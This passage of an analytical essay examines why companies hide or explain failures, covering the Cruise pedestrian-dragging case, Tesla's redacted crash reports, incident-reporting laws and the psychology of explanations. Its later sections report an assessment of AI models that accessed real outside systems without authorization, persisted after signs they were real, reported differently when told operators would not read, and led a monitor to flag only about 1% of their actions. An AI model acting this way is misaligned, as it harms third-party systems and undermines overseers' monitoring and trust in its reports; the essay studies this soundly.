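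0.5 × (100 + F) > 70,

so F has to exceed $40 million instead of $100 million.

Much of this improvement depends on the explanation losing its value when it comes late. If the company could stay silent, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and then regain just as much trust with the same explanation, F would have to exceed $70 million. How much trust explanations restore is a separate question.

In the model, a company is one person who knows what happened and compares expected costs. In a large company, the people who know about a failure may not be the ones who report it, and an executive who expects to leave within a year may care little about a penalty three years away.

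### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the lights. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the car had not detected that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

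The fullest account of what followed is a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license robotaxis (Cruise, 2024). The firm's lawyers examined over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. According to the review, a director at Cruise worked out from the car's data that it had moved again after the collision, and posted this to a channel with 77 employees at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 people attended a meeting about the crash at 6:00. At 6:28, the staff handling the crisis received a link to a 45-second video that showed the dragging.

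Cruise began briefing officials a few hours later. What they learned depended on who they were.

| Audience | What Cruise provided on 3 October | When Cruise provided the full facts |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended at the moment of impact, and a statement that the car had stopped at once | Not in the days after the crash; *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician |
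| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A spoken summary and a written report that both omitted the dragging, and a copy of the full video | 3 October on video, 3 November in writing |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | A briefing that omitted the dragging, with a video that played badly | 13 October, on video |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that omitted the dragging | 19 October, on video |
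| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, several times, and answers to questions about the dragging | 3 October |

Engineers had charted the car's movements by noon on 3 October. A month later, Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was meant to get out of the traffic. The error was implausible, because a driver who has just run somebody over would normally stay where they are, but it was explicable. Cruise had an explanation within a day but mostly didn't share it.

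### Deliberate omission and poor communication

The evidence of deliberate omission is strongest for what Cruise told journalists. Its senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 that morning and decided to leave the company's public statement as it was. One person at the meeting recalled them reasoning that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on. One employee messaged another that the leaders were "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". The communications team kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, although senior members of the team knew this was untrue. When a *Forbes* reporter asked about the dragging two days later, Cruise chose not to answer because it feared another round of coverage.

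Much of the company's failure to tell regulators about the dragging looks like incompetence. The employees who briefed them planned to play the whole video without explaining it, but the director sharing it had a poor internet connection at home. During the NHTSA meeting he paused the video at the point of impact and never resumed it. The company left the written reports to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. Before filing the ten-day update, he asked colleagues whether they had any news about the incident, particularly about the injured woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition, and the paralegal reported that nothing had changed.

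Other details are harder to excuse. The dragging was called "the biggest issue" in notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, yet when the video froze, nobody told the regulators what they had missed. There is some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the Department of Motor Vehicles did not notice the dragging. NHTSA asks on its form for a description of what happened during and after a crash, so the written reports were incomplete regardless of what officials had seen in the video.

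Cruise's review concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its strongest argument is that nobody who wanted to deceive one agency would send the full video to another on the same day. But Cruise paid for the review (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*), and the lawyers who conducted it did not interview any regulators.

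Ten months later the company admitted to something worse when it accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. The admission was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge as long as the company meets certain conditions. No court tested the evidence, and companies sometimes admit to a charge because a trial would cost them more. The admission and the review can both be partly right, because the charge concerned only the report, and a company can file a report it knows to be incomplete without planning to deceive every agency.

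### What the hiding cost

Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. The California Public Utilities Commission calculated a fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the commission lacked the full details. Carrier Management (2024) reported that this was the maximum and that Cruise, which had first offered $75,000, would pay it. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid another $1.5 million and had to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. The criminal fine was $500,000.

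If a hidden failure has a one-in-two chance of being discovered, a $2.1 million penalty deters hiding it only when disclosure would cost less than $2.1 million. General Motors had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. With so much money at stake, executives who considered only the fines would have had little reason to disclose a failure.

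The lost permit was a far heavier penalty. On 24 October 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars in California. Within days the company stopped its driverless service everywhere, and it then recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems. Its chief executive resigned, and by the end of the year the company had dismissed nine executives and cut almost a quarter of its workforce. The review called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, but only part of the loss counts as a penalty for hiding, because the department also declared the cars unsafe for public use and might have suspended even a candid company whose car had dragged somebody along a street.

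The end of the service is even harder to attribute. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). Cruise had lost a year to the suspension while Waymo expanded, so the crash probably contributed to both reasons.

Cruise was also unlikely to keep the secret. Over 100 employees knew, the city's police and fire departments had watched the video, and the Department of Motor Vehicles eventually learned of the dragging from another agency. One engineer later called the department's finding out "predictable". If q was 0.95, a penalty of about $5 million would have been enough to make hiding a $100 million loss unprofitable, and the permit was surely worth more.

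The review suggests that Cruise's leaders hardly considered the odds, rather than badly misjudging them. It describes executives so intent on correcting news stories blaming their car for the original collision that they neglected everything else. A penalty deters people only if they think about it at the time, and the executives made these decisions before seven in the morning, after a night of emergency meetings. The model therefore describes a company's incentives better than it predicts the company's behavior in the first hours of a crisis.

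### What Tesla keeps from the public

Tesla reports its crashes to the regulator but asks it to keep the important parts confidential. Most of these crashes involve driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human driver supervises. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla accounts for about 85% of the American reports on such systems, or nearly 4,000 crashes. He notes that this does not necessarily mean Tesla's systems are dangerous, because they probably also cover the most miles.

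In virtually all of these reports, Tesla blacks out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was one the system was designed for. It says these are "confidential business information". General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their descriptions.

In July 2026 Tesla reported 236 crashes, its highest monthly total. Four were fatal, and the company's own data showed that driver assistance was on in each. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, matched the fatal crashes to local news reports by comparing the place, time and type of car. In one, a Tesla turning left in Maryland failed to give way to a motorcycle, and three people died. Neither Tesla nor the police had told the public that driver assistance was involved in any of the four. The software may not have caused them, since a human driver was supposed to be watching the road, but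 nobody outside the company and the regulator can judge whether it did without the crash descriptions.

NHTSA itself receives the complete reports. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report such crashes, allows them to claim confidentiality for three fields, and Tesla claims it for all three. The agency can reject a claim, but until it does, federal law prevents it from sharing the information with anyone else, including state governments. A state official who wants to know why a car crashed on a local road has to ask the company or open a separate inquiry.

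Tesla's reason is more convincing for some fields than others. A rival that could match software versions to detailed crash descriptions would learn where Tesla's engineers were struggling and how quickly they improved. It is less clear what a rival would gain from knowing whether a road was within the system's intended area. The other carmakers' openness suggests the commercial harm is bearable, although they have far fewer crashes to describe.

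Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, has led to a broader claim of secrecy. Tesla began commercial service with a few of these cars in Austin on 3 September 2026, after itself certifying that they met all federal safety standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry, described in its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into the technical basis for that certification. It then sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, including one about a rule that a foot control must operate the brakes.

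Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the reply is one sentence stating that the entire file is confidential business information. It is hard to see how all of it could be a trade secret, since any passenger can see that the car has no brake pedal. But the agency has the answers, and a false one would be a serious offence. The inquiry is also about how Tesla certified a new car, so the case is evidence that the company is secretive in general, not that it hid a failure.

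The regulator already knows about Tesla's crashes, so the only uncertainty is whether the public will find out. Because the redactions are lawful, F is zero in the model, and the expected loss from keeping quiet is qD, which is less than D for any q below 1. A company that expects the public to react badly to its crash reports therefore gains by redacting them, without any dishonesty.

However, the practice harms everybody else by making failures inexplicable to the people they affect, even if the company understands them perfectly well. The bereaved families in Maryland cannot find out from the public record what the software was doing, whatever Tesla's engineers know.

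### Reporting rules and the chance of discovery

The American order raises q the most. Its current version took effect in June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if its automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For driverless cars, the five-day rule also covers any crash after which a vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly, except for some minor ones in which another vehicle hit the driverless car.

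Under these rules, a company must report a crash whatever its cause. This helps considerably with inexplicable failures, because the company can't delay its report by saying it doesn't yet know what went wrong. Even an unverified allegation of a crash starts the reporting period.

The rules also have gaps. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticized the 2025 version because companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash whose only serious consequence was a tow. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged while it works on a permanent regulation. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) declined to require reports of near misses, because of the burden on industry, or independent verification of companies' reports. The agency expects more than 9,500 reports a year and looks for missing ones by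 checking police reports, news stories and complaints. The closed-lane incidents that led to Waymo's freeway ban caused no reported collisions, so similar incidents could escape this system unless somebody filmed them.

The maximum fine looks impressive at first. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully faces up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series. But a single continuing violation would take almost 14 years to reach that limit. Cruise corrected its first report after 31 days and its second after 23. At today's rate, those 54 days would cost

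54 × $27,874 ≈ $1.5 million,

which happens to be what Cruise paid. A daily fine punishes long silences, whereas a developer in a crisis may only want to get through the next few weeks.

General AI laws impose similar duties with different triggers. Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. This wording covers inexplicable failures less well than the American crash order does. If a hospital patient dies after software gives bad advice, for example, a provider that can't explain the advice may argue that it doesn't know whether the software contributed. The Act leaves most of the rules for cars to separate vehicle legislation.

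California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery were 0.2, a $1 million fine would deter a developer from hiding an incident only when disclosing it cost less than $250,000.

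The chance of discovery may well be low for such companies. When a model misbehaves on a developer's own computers, employees may be the only witnesses, and the company may hold the only records. Cruise's crash, by contrast, happened on a busy street and left a trail of blood that a contractor photographed.

Whistleblower protection therefore matters more in AI companies than in road transport. California's act forbids developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting serious dangers, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. American vehicle law also offers rewards. An employee whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money, which would be $150,000 to $450,000 for a penalty as large as the one in Cruise's consent order. Such rewards make it riskier for a company to hide a failure that 100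 employees know about, but the company might respond by telling fewer of them, which would also make it harder for its engineers to find the cause.

### Making it cheaper to report

Aviation has tried to make honesty less risky as well as punish dishonesty. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA.

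The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots had been reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the agency will normally not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

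For a pilot, this brings D close to zero, so even a small penalty for not reporting is enough. The scheme works best for events that would otherwise stay unknown, and regulators lose little by forgiving a mistake they would never have heard about.

A robotaxi company would benefit less. Most of its D comes from how customers, journalists and politicians react, and a regulator can't prevent that by waiving a fine. Removing names would hardly help either, because a report about a driverless car in San Francisco could only concern one of a handful of companies, whereas there are many thousands of pilots. The companies' engineers might still use such a scheme to report near misses that the crash order doesn't cover.

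Confidential reports to the regulator are the closest equivalent for a company. California exempts its incident reports on frontier models from the state's public records law, and the redactions in Tesla's crash reports have a similar effect. The best argument for this secrecy is that companies will tell a regulator more if their reports aren't made public. Tesla's record doesn't show whether this is true, because the order requires it to describe its crashes just as it requires carmakers that publish their descriptions to do so. Confidentiality also means the public must rely on the regulator to notice a pattern and act on it.

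Fear of the public's reaction has some basis, because people think less of those who admit to using AI even when nothing has gone wrong. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with workers and organizations, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed their use of AI than in those who did not. Neither the wording of the disclosure nor whether it was voluntary or compulsory made any real difference.

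However, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. This extra loss works like a penalty F that the public imposes without a regulator. It gives people some reason to be honest when exposure is likely, but much less when it is unlikely. The experiments concerned everyday tasks, not accidents, so they can't show how large either loss would be after a crash, but they suggest that D includes a loss for having used a machine at all.

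### Aversion or ordinary liability?

Companies hid dangerous faults long before they sold self-driving cars. In 2015 General Motors, Cruise's parent, agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over an ignition switch that could cut a car's engine and disable its airbags. Prosecutors accused it of concealing the defect from regulators. The switch was a simple mechanical part. The prospect of lawsuits, recalls and lost sales was enough reason to hide the defect, without any added motive from opacity or dislike of machines in a human role.

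The Nissan's driver in the San Francisco crash is another example. The driver concealed their role by leaving the scene, even though they had no reason to fear the public's opinion of algorithms.

Aversion can therefore be called a cause of Cruise's silence only if it added to these ordinary motives, and there is some evidence that it did. In early news stories, reporters blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and the fire department's statement mentioned only a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle. Cruise later counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 mentions on social media, the sharpest rise after any incident in its history. Late that night, a vice-president wrote to a colleague that "we are under siege" and that they had no chance against such headlines. The executives plainly believed that the public was ready to condemn their car for something a human driver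 had started, and they decided how to deal with the press with this in mind.

The belief that people would be unfair to the machine doesn't explain everything that Cruise left out. The company was racing Waymo to open in new cities, and on the morning after the crash its managers were due to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet with the head of the Department of Motor Vehicles. According to people Welch interviewed, the chief executive had told staff to stand up to regulators the way Elon Musk does. A bus company with human drivers and similar ambitions might have been just as reluctant to volunteer that one of its vehicles had dragged a pedestrian. It would also have faced a large claim from her. Cruise's reported settlement with the injured woman, $8 million to $12 million according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, was several times its fines.

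Tesla's redactions are even weaker evidence. Tesla may fear public aversion, but redacting crash descriptions would also keep them from competitors and from lawyers looking for a pattern to use in court. Nothing comparable to Cruise's internal messages is public, so outsiders can only guess which motive matters most.

Neither the Cruise case nor the Tesla case shows that inexplicability encourages hiding. Cruise's engineers understood the failure within hours, and the public doesn't know which of Tesla's crashes its engineers can explain. In principle, the lack of an explanation could either encourage or discourage hiding. A developer that can't explain a failure can't reassure anyone, which raises D. But it also can't promise that the failure won't happen again, and each repetition gives the public another chance to notice, which raises q.

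An operator with both human-driven and driverless vehicles would provide a better test. If it reported its drivers' crashes promptly and in full but was slow and vague about similar crashes involving its driverless vehicles, ordinary liability could not easily explain the difference, because an injured pedestrian can sue in both cases. A city with a human-driven and a driverless bus fleet on the same routes could make this comparison, as long as the same reporting rules applied to both.

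## What explanations do for safety and for public acceptance

A company whose machine has hurt somebody can give an explanation that identifies the cause precisely enough for engineers to remove it, or one that makes people feel better about the machine. A single explanation may do both, as when engineers find a loose cable on a driverless bus, secure it and announce the repair. But engineers may also remove a fault that no passenger could understand, and a company may calm its passengers with a story that has nothing to do with the fault. People outside the company often can't tell which kind of explanation they are hearing. If either kind restores trust, a company that wants to limit its losses has little reason to pay the extra cost of finding the cause.

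### From a log to a tested fix

To remove a fault, engineers collect the logged data, reproduce the failure, identify its cause, fix it and test the fix. The invented car, for example, drove into a parked fire engine because a rule made it ignore stationary objects at motorway speed. The log shows that the sensors registered the fire engine. The engineers replay the sensor data, and the software again fails to brake. When they switch off the rule and replay the same data, it brakes. Since nothing else changed, the rule almost certainly caused the crash. But the rule was there to stop the car braking for bridges, so the engineers have to write a better one and test it on bridges as well as fire engines.

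The last step is easy to neglect. Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, but some of the reported incidents happened after the date the company said it had installed the fix.

Knowing the cause also makes the last step much cheaper. Suppose a driverless bus fails to brake for a pedestrian once in 10 million miles. If the engineers change the software without knowing what went wrong, they need about 30 million miles without a repeat before they can be 95% confident that the failure has become rarer. Now suppose they discover that it happens once in every 100 encounters with somebody carrying an open umbrella at dusk. An unrepaired bus would pass n staged encounters of this kind with probability

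0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 300.

Three hundred encounters on a test track can replace 30 million miles of driving on the road, but an explanation of the accident that only reassures people would not shorten the testing.

The same steps apply to AI models that carry out long tasks on computers. In July 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates such models, published an outline of how outsiders could investigate a model that had acted against its developers' intentions. The investigators would try to trace the behaviour to training runs that had rewarded it, and ask whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

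### Where the chain breaks for a neural network

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attempted much of this itself. In September 2026 it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they continued after seeing signs that the systems were real.

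The logs held more information than those from most car crashes because they included the reasoning that the models wrote between actions. This reasoning reads like an explanation, and Anthropic at first largely accepted it as one. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said that the models had mistaken the real systems for parts of a simulation. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. In September the company said that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had said.

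The researchers edited the logs and reran the models from chosen points so that they didn't have to rely on the models' own statements. The incident that worried them most involved the model Claude Mythos 5. When they showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time.

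The researchers then added stronger signs that the systems were real to the log, just before the model committed to a harmful plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting on a sincere belief that it was in a simulation, casting doubt on that belief should have changed its behaviour. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet made it abandon its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

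Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started.

These reruns are the strongest part of the analysis, and they resemble the replay of the fire-engine crash with and without the braking rule. But they show only which inputs alter the model's behaviour, not what inside the network produces it. The car's engineers could identify a rule and rewrite it, whereas "momentum" is a name for a pattern in the reruns, and nobody knows which of the model's numbers to change to remove it.

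Interpretability is supposed to fill this gap. The researchers used one tool that turns a network's internal activity into a paragraph of plain English, and another that measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. The model's reasoning referred to its surroundings as simulated on 234 occasions, and on 44 of these (19%) the first tool's description included a sign that the surroundings were real. With the second tool, the researchers found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often where the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6%) than in comparable text (8.2%).

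This might mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the first tool can make things up, and 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool gives the same sign when a model has no doubts. The tool also described some of the model's later answers as "building a justification for continuing", which may just be an accurate summary of the text the model was writing. Anthropic regards these results as only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. This is one of the best-documented failures of a large model, and the company that built the model examined it, but interpretability could not establish that the model had a hidden state.

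The company says it puts most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both are weak grounds for trust. The July account was based on the written reasoning, and the model's answers changed depending on who it was told would read them. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read.

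### Looking for the cause in training

The researchers found no single root cause in the model's training, but they found that the model had sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts there on the grounds that a website was only simulated, which was true. This happened in about 0.025% of training episodes and became less common over time, so training did not seem to be rewarding it.

A more promising lead was the company's decision to leave out a few training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and the company released it. Later the researchers took a copy of the model from midway through its training and finished the training with a broader set of such exercises. In simulated tests, this copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale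 from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The company concluded that leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed to the problem.

This is an intervention on a suspected cause, like switching off the braking rule. It shows that the exercises help, but it doesn't establish what caused the problem or explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models.

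Testing the fix is harder still. In a simulated version of the security test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. But two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, did so in only 21% and 22%, so the newer models may simply lack whatever made Mythos 5 exceptional. The newer models also took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and nobody can be sure how they would behave if they believed this mistakenly.

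### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

When a lot is at stake, most people don't seem to want developers to replace large, hard-to-explain networks with simpler systems that people can follow but that make more errors. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People liked AI decisions that somebody could explain, and thought explanations mattered more where the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. But when they had to choose between explanation and accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same conditions.

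The choice between accuracy and explanation also depends on what the system is for. In an earlier study, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) put this choice to two citizens' juries, which heard evidence and deliberated. The jurors favoured accuracy for medical decisions, but for recruitment and criminal justice they valued an explanation at least as highly. This distinction is sensible, because a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to contest the decision, while a patient having a stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis. A bus passenger, much like the patient, needs accuracy more than an explanation.

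Experts may not insist on understanding either. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Perfection Not Required*, interviewed 11 software engineers at their own company about a tool that translates code from one programming language to another. The engineers knew that the translations might contain errors, but they were reassured because any code would go through the usual tests and reviews before anybody used it. The researchers named this theme "acceptance through verification, not understanding". The sample is tiny, and engineers can test code themselves, whereas bus passengers have to rely on somebody else to check the bus.

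These studies measure which system people would choose before an accident. The choice afterward is different, because investigating a failure doesn't make the machine less accurate. An investigation does take the company time and money, and it may reveal something embarrassing. People who prefer accurate machines to explainable ones can therefore still insist that somebody find out why a bus hit a pedestrian.

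### Opacity and the passenger's mental model

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017), in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, named opacity as one of three psychological obstacles to self-driving cars, along with ethical dilemmas and overreaction to accidents. They argued that trusting something means making oneself vulnerable to it, which is uncomfortable when people can't predict what it will do. Passengers also notice a car's rare failures but not the many small things it does well. A survey at the time had found that 78% of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

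They proposed finding out what information people need to form a mental model of the car, a simplified idea of what it perceives and what rules it follows. They did not recommend full transparency, because a complete account would overwhelm the passenger with detail, and they cited research in which too much explanation of a car's actions made people more anxious. Pedestrians and other drivers would also need a mental model of the car, since they constantly guess at one another's intentions.

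A good mental model of a machine makes people safer. A pedestrian who knows that a driverless bus shows a green light only once it has detected her can wait for the light. But Shariff and colleagues wanted researchers to look for the information that best produces "predictability, trust and comfort", and information can make people more comfortable without helping them predict what the machine will do. A display of every pedestrian the bus has detected comforts a passenger but may give her no information about the ones it has missed.

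To counter overreaction to accidents, the three researchers suggested that politicians might offer "fear placebos", inexpensive and highly visible gestures that calm the public without giving up the benefits of self-driving cars. This is defensible when the fear really is exaggerated. But somebody has to decide whether it is, and a placebo offered in response to a real fault removes the pressure to repair it. The article is a commentary and did not test its proposals. Later experiments suggest that opacity is a smaller obstacle than the researchers supposed.

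### Reasons that work without informing

People often accept a reason without examining it. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people about to use a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which gives no information, 93% agreed, about as many as when the person claimed to be in a hurry. With 20 pages to copy, the empty reason had no effect, and only claiming to be in a hurry helped. People seem to have thought about the reason when the favour was larger, so an empty explanation may help a company less after a death than after a minor fault.

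Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used an app that recommends food, with a real explanation of its advice, an empty one or none. Those who saw empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The stakes of bad dietary advice are also low, closer to those of the five-page request than the 20-page one.

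A true explanation can mislead too. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), people used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. After seeing the aid make errors, they distrusted it unless they had been told why it might err. According to Weisz and colleagues, this explanation increased people's trust in the aid and reliance on it even when this was unwarranted. Knowing why a machine sometimes fails is useful only if it helps a person recognize when it is failing. Otherwise, the explanation makes errors less alarming without reducing the danger. Weisz and colleagues also cite work by Ehrlich and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow a poor recommendation when it came with a good reason.

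A developer could exploit this. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, studied bail software that relied on race and gender. Because other facts about a defendant correlate with both, they could write a summary of the software that mentioned neither and still closely matched its decisions. People who knew the field were much more willing to trust the software after reading such a summary. An explanation can therefore pass the obvious test of matching the machine's decisions while hiding what its readers would object to.

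Explanations can mislead software too. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated language-model monitors would have flagged Mythos 5's actions. It flagged only about 1% of them, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

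In experiments by Lima and colleagues, giving an ordinary reason for an AI system's decision did not reduce blame. A company that explains itself may therefore regain its customers' trust and still be blamed.

### Apologies

When a machine does the explaining itself, it often apologizes too. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on apologies by AI systems. Early studies generally found that an apology can repair trust, but with mixed effects. In one study, a robot's apology restored its likeability but did much less for how intelligent people thought it was, which is reasonable because an apology is no evidence of competence. The review also warns of overtrust, where people rely on a system more than is safe for them.

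*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of apology in a preregistered experiment with 162 people. A fictional user, Alice, catches a chatbot giving the wrong time for a reservation, inventing a source, or steering her towards nursing and teaching after she says she likes solving problems. The chatbot then makes a bare apology, an empathic one about the harm to her, or an explanatory one about how the error arose. Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose one.

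Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the chatbot's mistake. They preferred empathy when it had given biased career advice, and had no clear preference when it had invented a source. The chatbot always corrected its mistake after apologizing, so the experiment can't show whether a good apology makes up for a fault that remains.

The researchers wrote both the mistakes and the explanations, so none of the explanations came from investigating an error. In the explanatory apology for the career advice, the chatbot attributes its assumption to stereotypes in its training data. This is plausible, but a real chatbot could produce the same sentence without any access to the cause. Participants preferred something that sounded like an explanation, though neither they nor Alice could check it.

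Apologies may also direct attention to the wrong party. Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, sets out an argument that they can harm society by leading people to misattribute responsibility. If a driverless bus apologizes to a pedestrian it has hit, she may feel that the responsible party has apologized, even though people at the company made the decisions that mattered. In some earlier experiments reviewed by Ashktorab and colleagues, a robot that also offered a plan to put the error right seemed more capable than one that only apologized. Such an apology may also be more useful, because people can later compare the plan with what happened.

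### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's July account shows how a company can publish a reassuring story without meaning to deceive anyone. One reason it gave for "cautious optimism" was that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack unprompted after it identified its target as real. When the researchers reran that model from the same point for the September assessment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. The company now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

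Readers of the July account could not have discovered this because they had neither the model nor the log. They are in a better position to check parts of the September assessment.

| Claim | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 explained away signs that it had reached real systems | The log, and reruns of the model | Anybody can read the published log; reruns need access to the model |
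| It may have had doubts that it did not write down | Readings of its internal activity | Only people with access to the network's internals |
| Leaving out some training exercises probably made it worse | A comparison of differently trained copies | Only people with access to the training |
| No other incident was as severe | An automated search of about 481 million logs | Only people with access to the logs |
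| Newer models behave better | Simulated tests | Outsiders could build similar tests |

Several conclusions also rest on the company's judgement. It rated how worrying each model's behaviour was and calls these ratings subjective. It relied heavily on language models to classify the results and could not check every classification by hand. It also judged that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment and that current training methods can probably correct them. The public would most like to hear these last two conclusions, but their evidence is the hardest for outsiders to check.

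A company that only wanted a good story would probably not have published much of this assessment. It withdraws an earlier, more flattering account and admits a training mistake that nobody outside the company could have found. The prospect of outside review also helped before the review began. While assembling logs to share with METR, the company discovered that its first search had missed some, and these led it to the fourth incident.

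METR's investigation is due to run for at least eight weeks, with access to logs and to employees, whom the company will allow to share confidential information. Some outside reviews have had less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw far more, but the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made. Readers still have to rely on trust, though trusting METR is an improvement on trusting Anthropic.

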